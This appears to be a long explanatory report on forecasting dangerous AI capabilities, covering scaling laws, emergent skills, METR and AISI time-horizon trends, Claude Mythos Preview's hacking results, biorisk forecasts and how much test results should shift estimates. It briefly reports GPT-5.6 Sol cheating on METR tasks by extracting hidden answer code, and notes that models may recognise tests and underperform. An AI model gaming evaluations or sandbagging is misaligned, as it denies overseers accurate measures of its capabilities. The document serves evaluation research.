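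A more practical objection is that the all-or-nothing measure may be the one that matters for danger. An attacker whose model completes 49 of the 50 steps of a break-in may have achieved nothing, so the harm people can do with a model may rise abruptly even if its success rate on single steps rises smoothly.

An abrupt rise can still be predictable. If p climbs smoothly, a forecaster can extend its curve and calculate p⁵⁰ in advance. But small errors in estimating p become large errors in predicting success on the whole task. If the forecaster expects p to be between 0.97 and 0.99, the predicted chance of success ranges from 22 to 61 per cent. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows how many steps the task takes and that mistakes are independent. In practice, a model that misinterprets the task will get many steps wrong together, and some models can go back and correct their mistakes.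 Many dangerous tasks also lack a graded measure that rises steadily and is known to track the skill.

### How many tasks follow a smooth curve

Later studies examined how often forecasts of task scores succeed. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) gave a fairly hopeful answer, drawing on many existing models instead of a few new ones. With only five models spread over several orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth S-shaped curve can look like a jump. With more models, the S-shape was visible on tasks that Wei's team had labelled emergent. Using only models that scored slightly above chance, the researchers could often forecast where the steep part would come.

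In the same year Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed predicting when a skill will appear by fine-tuning smaller models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning lets the skill appear at a smaller model size. A forecaster can measure how much that size changes with different amounts of extra training, then estimate what it would be with none. The method works only if someone has already thought of the task and collected examples of it.

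In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

Some of this irregularity may come from how the experiments were set up. On a reading test called BoolQ, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared among models with a wider range of losses. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues also compared models trained on two collections of web text. Which models did better on a question-answering test at a given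 loss depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web text or on computer code. The figure of 39 per cent therefore fairly describes current practice and may improve with better methods, but a forecaster who picks a task and draws a line through the results should still expect to be wrong quite often.

Loss is a better guide to capabilities when models are trained on the same data. In their 2026 work on small experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have much the same capabilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, settings or architecture. This lets a researcher compare two designs with little compute, but it doesn't show what models will be able to do at a loss that none has yet reached.

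Another approach is to use details that a model's average loss leaves out. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can have the same average loss but make very different mistakes. They trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs, each scored repeatedly on 66 tasks. The network uses a model's errors on individual tokens and its scores over the first 20 per cent of a run to forecast its scores over the rest. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves, even though the team gave those curves the true future loss. The network's forecasts were also more accurate than the curves' for kinds of model it had not seen in training.

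This is real progress. Hu and colleagues' network also gave a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain the true score 80 per cent of the time did so 77.6 per cent of the time. But the average error over 66 tasks can be low even if the forecasts miss an occasional jump, and for a dangerous skill, the jump is the most important thing to predict. The network also needs a history of scores on a task, so it can't forecast a skill that nobody is testing.

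### Luck in the training run

Chance affects what a model can do, but all these methods assume that the next model's size and data determine its skills. Each training run has a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and often the order in which it sees its data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly could not, although they differed only in the seed.

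The proportion of runs that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped. If the share of successful runs rises only from 45 to 55 per cent, the most common result switches from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model at each size may therefore see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth rise, depending on the random seeds. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure of error, so Schaeffer's explanation can't account for every jump. The size at which a skill appears in a single series of models also doesn't mark the smallest size at which a model could learn it. In the addition experiment, some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did.

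Repeating the experiment with full-sized language models would be very expensive, so the team took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, wiped the final layers and retrained them from 80 random seeds. The training data mixed ordinary news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format in every run. Replacing the final layers is a rough substitute for training a new model, and answering in a set format is a modest skill, but the split resembles the one in the toy models.

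A company normally trains its largest model only once, so it sees only one of the possible outcomes. For warning purposes, the first model to acquire a dangerous skill matters more than the typical model. Suppose ten companies each train a model of the same size, and each model has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring the skill. A forecast that a typical model of that size will lack the skill is correct, yet there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will have it. This figure is only a rough guide, because the companies use similar data and methods and their results would not be independent. A sound forecast would still have to give the probability that a training run of a given size produces the skill, and hardly anyone has enough large runs to estimate it.

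### Warning from inside the model

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) criticize both sides of the dispute for arguing from the shape of test curves. They would rather look for a mechanism inside the model that explains the skill. Researchers have not yet found one for most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei has catalogued. If such a mechanism forms before the skill appears, it could also give warning.

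*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified a mechanism of this kind for a few simple skills. The researchers studied Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and with ten random seeds at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed.

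The skill appeared at the same time as changes in the model's attention heads, components that control how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from a copy of the model saved just after the skill appeared and inserted them into a copy saved just before. Inserting the patterns of 16 heads restored most of the missing performance, so the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed for the skill.

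In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used an even earlier component to predict when a skill called induction would appear. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalrymple" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, a model capable of induction will predict "Dalrymple" next. Other researchers had already found that models first develop an attention head that attends to the previous token, and that induction builds on it. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different random seeds, and recorded when this precursor and induction each appeared.

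Induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs formed the precursors in almost the same order as they acquired the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means exactly the same order. The precursors gave a median notice of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median notice of only 50 steps, because it was really detecting the skill as it arrived. A high correlation alone is therefore a poor test of a forecast, and Howe argues that anyone claiming an early warning should report how much notice it gives.

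Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new runs. The rule gave a 300-step window in which induction should appear. This prediction was correct in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

An alarm also must not go off when no new skill is coming. Howe tested this with "blocked" models that could never acquire induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The precursor never formed in these models, so the rule raised no false alarms. But in that language, attention to the preceding token was useful only for induction. Howe therefore designed a second language in which it was also useful for other reasons. There the precursor formed in the blocked models too, and the simple rule gave false alarms in all 10 blocked runs. A rule that required the precursor and a slight early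 improvement in the model's behaviour at once gave no false alarms in either language, and its median notice in the second was 1,900 steps.

The 975-step gap also changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap more than twice as long. But the alarm came at a roughly constant proportion of the way to the skill's appearance, about 84 per cent across 80 runs. An alarm at step 5,000 would thus imply that the skill will appear near step 5,950. Howe tested this pattern on five further runs and it held in all of them, but nobody knows why the proportion is about 84 per cent.

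These results show that forecasting a sudden skill is possible in principle, which was in doubt. But they cover one skill in very small models, and they depend on a precursor that researchers had already discovered by studying the inner workings of models. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for finding flaws in software or planning the synthesis of a virus. Companies also don't have blocked copies of their largest models for measuring false alarms, though Howe thinks they could build some. If a notice of 15 per cent carried over to a three-month training run, it would amount to about two weeks, and only the company training the model would receive it.

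### Skills added after pretraining

The scaling laws above describe pretraining, but developers now train models further before releasing them. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. Many models also use extra computing power when they run, for example to write out long chains of reasoning, check their work or try a problem several times. Both changes can make a model much better at solving problems without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so the improvement doesn't show up in the pretraining loss.

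On the 50-step task, a model with p at 0.95 finishes 8 per cent of the time. If reinforcement learning teaches it to catch and correct half its mistakes, p rises to 0.975 and it finishes 28 per cent of the time. If p stays at 0.95 but the model makes ten independent attempts and can tell which one worked, its chance of success is 55 per cent. A forecaster who had predicted the pretraining loss perfectly would have missed both improvements.

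In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to reason in steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems only once it had about 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow written instructions seemed to help only models of about 68 billion parameters and to harm those with 8 billion or fewer. Soon afterwards, other researchers got this training to work in smaller models of a different design, so a size threshold can depend on the methods people are using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review by a large group of experts, gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. It adds that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

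In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well the computing power used in pretraining predicts the highest scores models reach after later training. They used scores on six tests from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pretraining computing power, they estimated a near-ceiling, the score that 98 per cent of the finished models failed to exceed. They then checked whether a ceiling fitted to one period held in the next. On four of the six tests, the share of later models at or below the earlier ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On difficult mathematics the ceiling kept rising, as later models did better than earlier ones with the same amount of pretraining.

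Later training also added more on some tests than on others. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the ceiling on tests that mostly require knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. Dangerous tasks such as breaking into a network are probably more like mathematics than knowledge tests, because they require long chains of correct steps and a computer can often check whether an attempt has worked. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

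Encouragingly, the study found that the ceiling rose with computing power more consistently than the scores of models fresh from pretraining, among which a larger model sometimes did worse than a smaller one. So the computing power used in pretraining still gives a useful estimate of what skilled developers can get out of a model with existing methods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of method could raise the ceiling at the same computing power. Forecasters would discover this only when new models started to beat their predictions. A new method could even raise the ceiling of a model that had been on sale for months, with no new pretraining run to alert anyone.

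### From a test score to danger

No formula has been fitted to predict harm from test scores, because there is no series of AI-assisted catastrophes to supply the data. Researchers can track how models' scores on hacking and biology tests change over time, but they have to use their judgement to decide at what score a model becomes dangerous.

That level depends partly on who is using the model. If p is 0.90, a model working alone finishes the 50-step task only 0.5 per cent of the time. An expert who can do 45 of the steps without error, and needs the model's help with the other five, would finish 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Testing the model alone would make it look harmless, even though it had become very useful to a small number of people. Conversely, a model might score highly on questions about viruses but be little help to someone without a laboratory. The score alone can't show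 whether the model removes the hardest obstacle or one that a determined person could already have overcome.

People may also fail to test for the skill that turns out to matter, and even a perfect scaling law for every existing test would give no warning of it. Ganguli and colleagues observed that developers often don't know what a model can do until somebody gives it the right input. The makers of the text game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. To illustrate the risk, Ganguli's team at Anthropic asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida dataset would reoffend, a use that the team considered wrong and that nobody had designed the models for. They warned that harmful skills could appear in large models in the same unplanned way and be hard to anticipate.

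## How well have dangerous capabilities been forecast in practice?

Forecasters have no formula for predicting dangerous capabilities, so they either extend the recent trend in models' test scores or ask experts. Forecasts from trends in software and hacking have correctly predicted improvement but have often underestimated its speed. Biology experts greatly underestimated how well models would do on a hard virology test, then overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory.

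### Measuring tasks by how long people take

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

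METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it arrives at the figure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified notation the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has a one in two chance on a two-hour task, a one in three chance on a four-hour task and an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

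A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

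### How fast horizons have grown

If horizons double at a steady rate, a forecaster needs only the latest horizon and the doubling time. But estimates of the doubling time keep falling. METR's figure for the whole period since 2019 is about 196 days, or growth of about 3.6 times a year. For models released since 2023, the figure was 165 days until January, when METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and it dropped to 131. In November METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The doubling time was by then about 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate of doubling, horizons grow tenfold in a year.

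The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work on hacking, using tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of task at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the faster trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a steeper trend.

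These doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid growth in earlier years.

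AISI and METR have both run short of hard tasks. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust. Its November update added longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates.

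Horizons on real work may be much shorter than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared trends like METR's with data OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. For the same models, the benchmark trend implied 80 per cent horizons 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. This is a strong objection to reading a horizon as a measure of how much of a job a model can take over. The objection is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can usually check whether a break-in has worked, as in the benchmark tasks. Even so, AISI's simulated networks lack the defenders that real networks often have.

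### Trend forecasts that events have tested

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted how far the best model's horizon would rise from its level of about five hours. She expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance of a figure between 15 and 40. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. By 5 March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had concluded that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

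If the working week in METR's November update means about 40 hours, the January forecast was too low, and the March forecast may turn out too high. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in between. Much of the January error came from the choice of doubling time. Over thirteen months, a five-hour horizon grows to 18 hours if it doubles every seven months and to 48 hours if it doubles every four months. Cotra saw that recent progress might be faster than the long-run trend, but she adjusted for it only slightly.

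People who expect faster progress have also been wrong. In early 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter of that. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

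Some forecasts are difficult to score. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the model's scores on other tests to predict a horizon of about 16 hours. METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR's tasks could no longer clearly distinguish a model that met the prediction from one that far exceeded it.

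### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as a leap in hacking skill. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests and had been released without leading to a catastrophe.

The fullest review of the public evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months). On the central estimate, it reached in April a score that the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to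 5 months).

Most of the benchmarks in the index test exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic had found the same improvement in its own trials. Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control over what a program runs, which earlier models could rarely do.

Informed people could miss the jump because there were two versions of the model. Several of the early comparisons used a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through development, that was close to GPT-5.5. AISI tested both versions on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number GPT-5.5 later managed. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, and also finished a second simulation,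 Cooling Tower, which no previous model had completed. With only ten attempts each, the difference between six and three successes could be luck, but Epoch AI's index draws on far more tasks and supports the same conclusion.

Many of the benchmarks were also saturated, meaning that the best models already scored close to the maximum, so models with very different abilities could get similar scores. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became clear on newer and harder tests such as ExploitBench, in which models try to build attacks on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers.

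The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also had reason for doubt. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in their code, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems any better than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its developers had already run several AI scanners on it, so earlier tools had left little for Mythos Preview to find. The result also doesn't show whether the model could exploit a flaw once found.

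It remained unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Part of this rise may have come from extra searching, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. People who search far harder will find more flaws even with the tools they already have. The start-up AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it unprompted in a large program, so this does not show that the small models would have done as well.

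A fair test would give old and new models the same budget and the same unexamined code. No benchmark that could still distinguish between the best models did this for source code. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantages lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. Those advantages save human experts a lot of checking, so they could matter even if the model found few flaws that others would have missed.

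### What biologists expected

Biology has no comparable trend line, so forecasters have mostly asked experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. One question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped write the test.

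*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute says that models gained some of the skills in the survey within months of the respondents' answers. Respondents therefore misjudged what models could already do as much as how they would improve, and testing current models before asking for forecasts might have prevented the mistake.

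The same institute later scored a forecast that erred in the other direction, by being too high. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 beginners eight weeks and a stocked laboratory to complete three tasks used in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had AI models from mid-2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks. The median forecast for the group with AI was 27 per cent, but 5.2 per cent succeeded. For the group without AI, the median forecast was 12 per cent and 6.6 per cent succeeded.

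Those percentages mean that about four people succeeded with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models, but it was very unlikely to miss one as large as people had predicted, because a success rate of 27 per cent would have meant about 21 successes. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 per cent without AI and 16 per cent with it. Virologists did worst, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, mainly because they overestimated how well beginners would manage without AI.

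The respondents who placed the virology result after 2030 were predicting a test score, while those who overestimated the laboratory result were predicting what people could do with help from a model. Neither error shows that experts generally expect too much or too little. The first survey also asked about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if a model matched the top team of virologists. A model did match the team, but when the institute put a similar question to the second panel, the median answer was still 0.3 per cent. The second panel's estimate did not show the fivefold rise that the first panel had predicted, though the panels and the wording differed, so the two answers are not necessarily inconsistent.

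### How early a warning has to come

Errors of this kind are manageable if the warning level is low enough. Take an invented case in which a model becomes dangerous when it can do 40-hour hacking tasks. Horizons double every 4 months, the developer needs 6 months to build safeguards, and it tests its models every 3 months. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, so the developer learns only 3 months later that its models have passed the level, and then needs 6 more months. The warning must therefore come 9 months before the danger. If W is the warning level, D the dangerous level, m the months of notice required and T the doubling time, then

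W = D / 2^(m/T)

With D at 40 hours, m at 9 and T at 4, W is about 8.4 hours.

That figure assumes every model arrives on trend. Suppose the developer sets the warning level at 8.4 hours and its latest model falls just short. Two months later it trains a model that is 7 months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview was on Epoch AI's index. That model can already do 40-hour tasks, a month before the next test and seven months before the safeguards will be ready. To allow for a surprise of that size, the developer needs 16 months of notice, which lowers the warning level to 2.5 hours. The table works through the example for the whole of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview.

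| How far ahead of trend a model may arrive | Notice needed | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 9 months | 8.4 hours |
| 3 months | 12 months | 5 hours |
| 7 months | 16 months | 2.5 hours |
| 13 months | 22 months | 53 minutes |

Applying the index to horizons is a simplification, since a model can be further ahead on one measure than on another, but the example is realistic. GPT-5 had a time horizon of nearly 2.5 hours on METR's software tasks in August 2025. A developer holding off until the horizon reached 8.4 hours would have waited until about February 2026, when Opus 4.6 appeared. By November 2026, models were finishing week-long tasks.

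If no early model arrives, a warning level as low as 2.5 hours makes the developer finish its safeguards seven months before it needs them, and people may come to regard the warning as a false alarm. With these numbers, testing monthly instead of every three months raises the level only to about 3.5 hours, but preparing most of the safeguards in advance, so that the last stage takes one month instead of six, raises it to about 6 hours.

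The doubling time matters just as much. If the developer had relied on METR's long-run figure of about seven months, it would have set the warning level at about 16 hours. With horizons actually doubling every four months, that level would have given it only five months' notice, less than it needed for the safeguards alone.

Capabilities may now be advancing faster because AI systems help to build their successors. METR examined this with unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the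 evidence that METR found most informative. If the doubling time in the example fell from four months to two, the warning level would drop from 8.4 hours to about 1.8, even before allowing for a model that arrives early.

### The margins companies chose

Companies first measured their safety margins in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, that December, called for tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase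 and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

The warning time such a margin gives depends on how quickly effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months, the same notice as in the first row of the table. Anthropic's original margin would then have covered three months between tests and six months of work on safeguards, with no spare time if a model arrived early. But the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards were not ready, and a company that really would pause can manage with less notice. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, a change that alone lowers the warning level in the example from 8.4 hours to 5.

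A safety margin measured in effective compute also protects a developer only if dangerous skills grow at a similar rate to effective compute. Training after pretraining can improve those skills without a matching increase in effective compute, so a developer could use up most of its margin without noticing.

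## Can tests show that a dangerous threshold has been crossed?

A safety margin protects a company only if its tests show when a model has reached the warning level. In biology, quick tests used to provide good evidence that a model was not dangerous, because a model that could not answer questions about viruses was unlikely to help anyone make one. Models now pass most of these tests, so the tests no longer provide that reassurance, but passing them does not prove that a model is dangerous. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but they are slow, and experts still disagree about how to interpret the largest one.

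### From a feared harm to a set of questions

Companies define their thresholds by harms that nobody can safely test. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, defines "High" capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Researchers therefore identify the skills the harm would require and set harmless tasks that use the same skills. They also need a scoring rule and human results for comparison.

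The Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists in 2025, is a typical example. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the model must identify every correct one (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The questions were hard enough that experts averaged only about 22 per cent, although they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

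Testers must also get the model's best performance out of it, which is called elicitation, and someone must decide what score counts as crossing the threshold. Even then, the score is only a stand-in for the danger. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) discusses this problem using a term from psychology. A test has construct validity if it accurately reflects what it is supposed to measure. Kearns points out that people want to know whether a system can do mathematics and don't really care how it does on one set of questions.

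### Why passing and failing are unequal evidence

A test for a dangerous capability can help rule out the danger if a model fails, but a pass isn't enough to show that the model is dangerous. Similarly, someone who fails a written driving test probably isn't ready to drive, but passing doesn't prove that they can handle a car. A model that lacks biological knowledge can't guide a novice through biological work, but a model with that knowledge may still be a poor guide.

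A failed test is reassuring only if the model made a real attempt and had what it needed to pass. A good driver might fail a written test because it was in a language they couldn't read. Zhang and colleagues scored a model's refusal to answer as zero on one of the tests they used. This scoring fairly measures what an ordinary user would get from the model, but it understates what someone who got past the safeguards could get.

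Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, or perform below their ability, whether deliberately or not. One task in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, is to write instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The model did worse in simulation than in a real laboratory, where all three attempts produced the right DNA. The researchers suspect that in the simulation the model did not always check its work, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, they kept showing it the error messages until its instructions ran. Three attempts are very few, but the result shows that a model that fails a test can succeed at the same task when a user keeps reporting its errors.

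A pass can be misleading too, because a model that has seen the answers can pass from memory. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) explained that the company was dropping a leading programming test because some of its items were flawed and material from it had leaked into models' training data. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two of the biology tests posted in full online, where companies could also collect them as training data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one remedy. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published and asked its model to predict which hypotheses they would support. The model can't have memorised these results, but 21 is a small sample.

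### What a result does to the odds

An example shows how much a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. Its test catches 90 per cent of the models that have crossed and wrongly flags 30 per cent of those that haven't.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have crossed the threshold. The test flags 90 of these, along with 270 of the 900 that have not crossed it. A flagged model therefore has a 25 per cent chance (90 out of 360) of having crossed it. The test clears the other 640 models, of which 10 have crossed. The test is still useful despite its many false alarms, because a negative result lowers the chance that a model has crossed the threshold from 10 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

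If the testers are poor at elicitation and catch only half of the dangerous models, the test clears 680 models, of which 50 have crossed the threshold. A model that tests negative then still has about a 7 per cent chance of having crossed it. The company can truthfully announce that its model showed no dangerous capability, but this should barely reassure anyone who put the chance at 10 per cent before the test.

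The general rule for a positive result is

odds after = odds before × s / f

where s is the share of dangerous models that the test flags and f is the share of the others that it flags. In the first example the odds go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, because s is three times f. For a negative result, the multiplier is (1 − s)/(1 − f).

Under the same rule, a saturated test is of little use. If the test flags 99 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of the others, a positive result raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 10.4 per cent. A negative result would still be informative, but few models produce one.

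In medicine, researchers can estimate how often a test detects a condition and how often it gives a false alarm by trying it on patients whose condition they already know. Nobody can do this for AI models, because there is no agreed list of models that have crossed the threshold. Companies therefore have to judge how strong the evidence from a test is, and careful people can disagree.

### When the quick tests stopped reassuring

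Until recently, models did worse than experts on biology tests, which companies could use to help rule out danger. METR (2026), a post by one of the organisers of the laboratory trial described below, reports that by early 2025 o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities. A good score could no longer show whether a model was dangerous or merely knowledgeable.

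Harder tests can restore some of the lost information. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data. Older tests mostly used tidy charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. Current models can still fail such a test, though the next generation may not. Even if a model passed, we still wouldn't know whether it could help a person who doesn't know what to ask.

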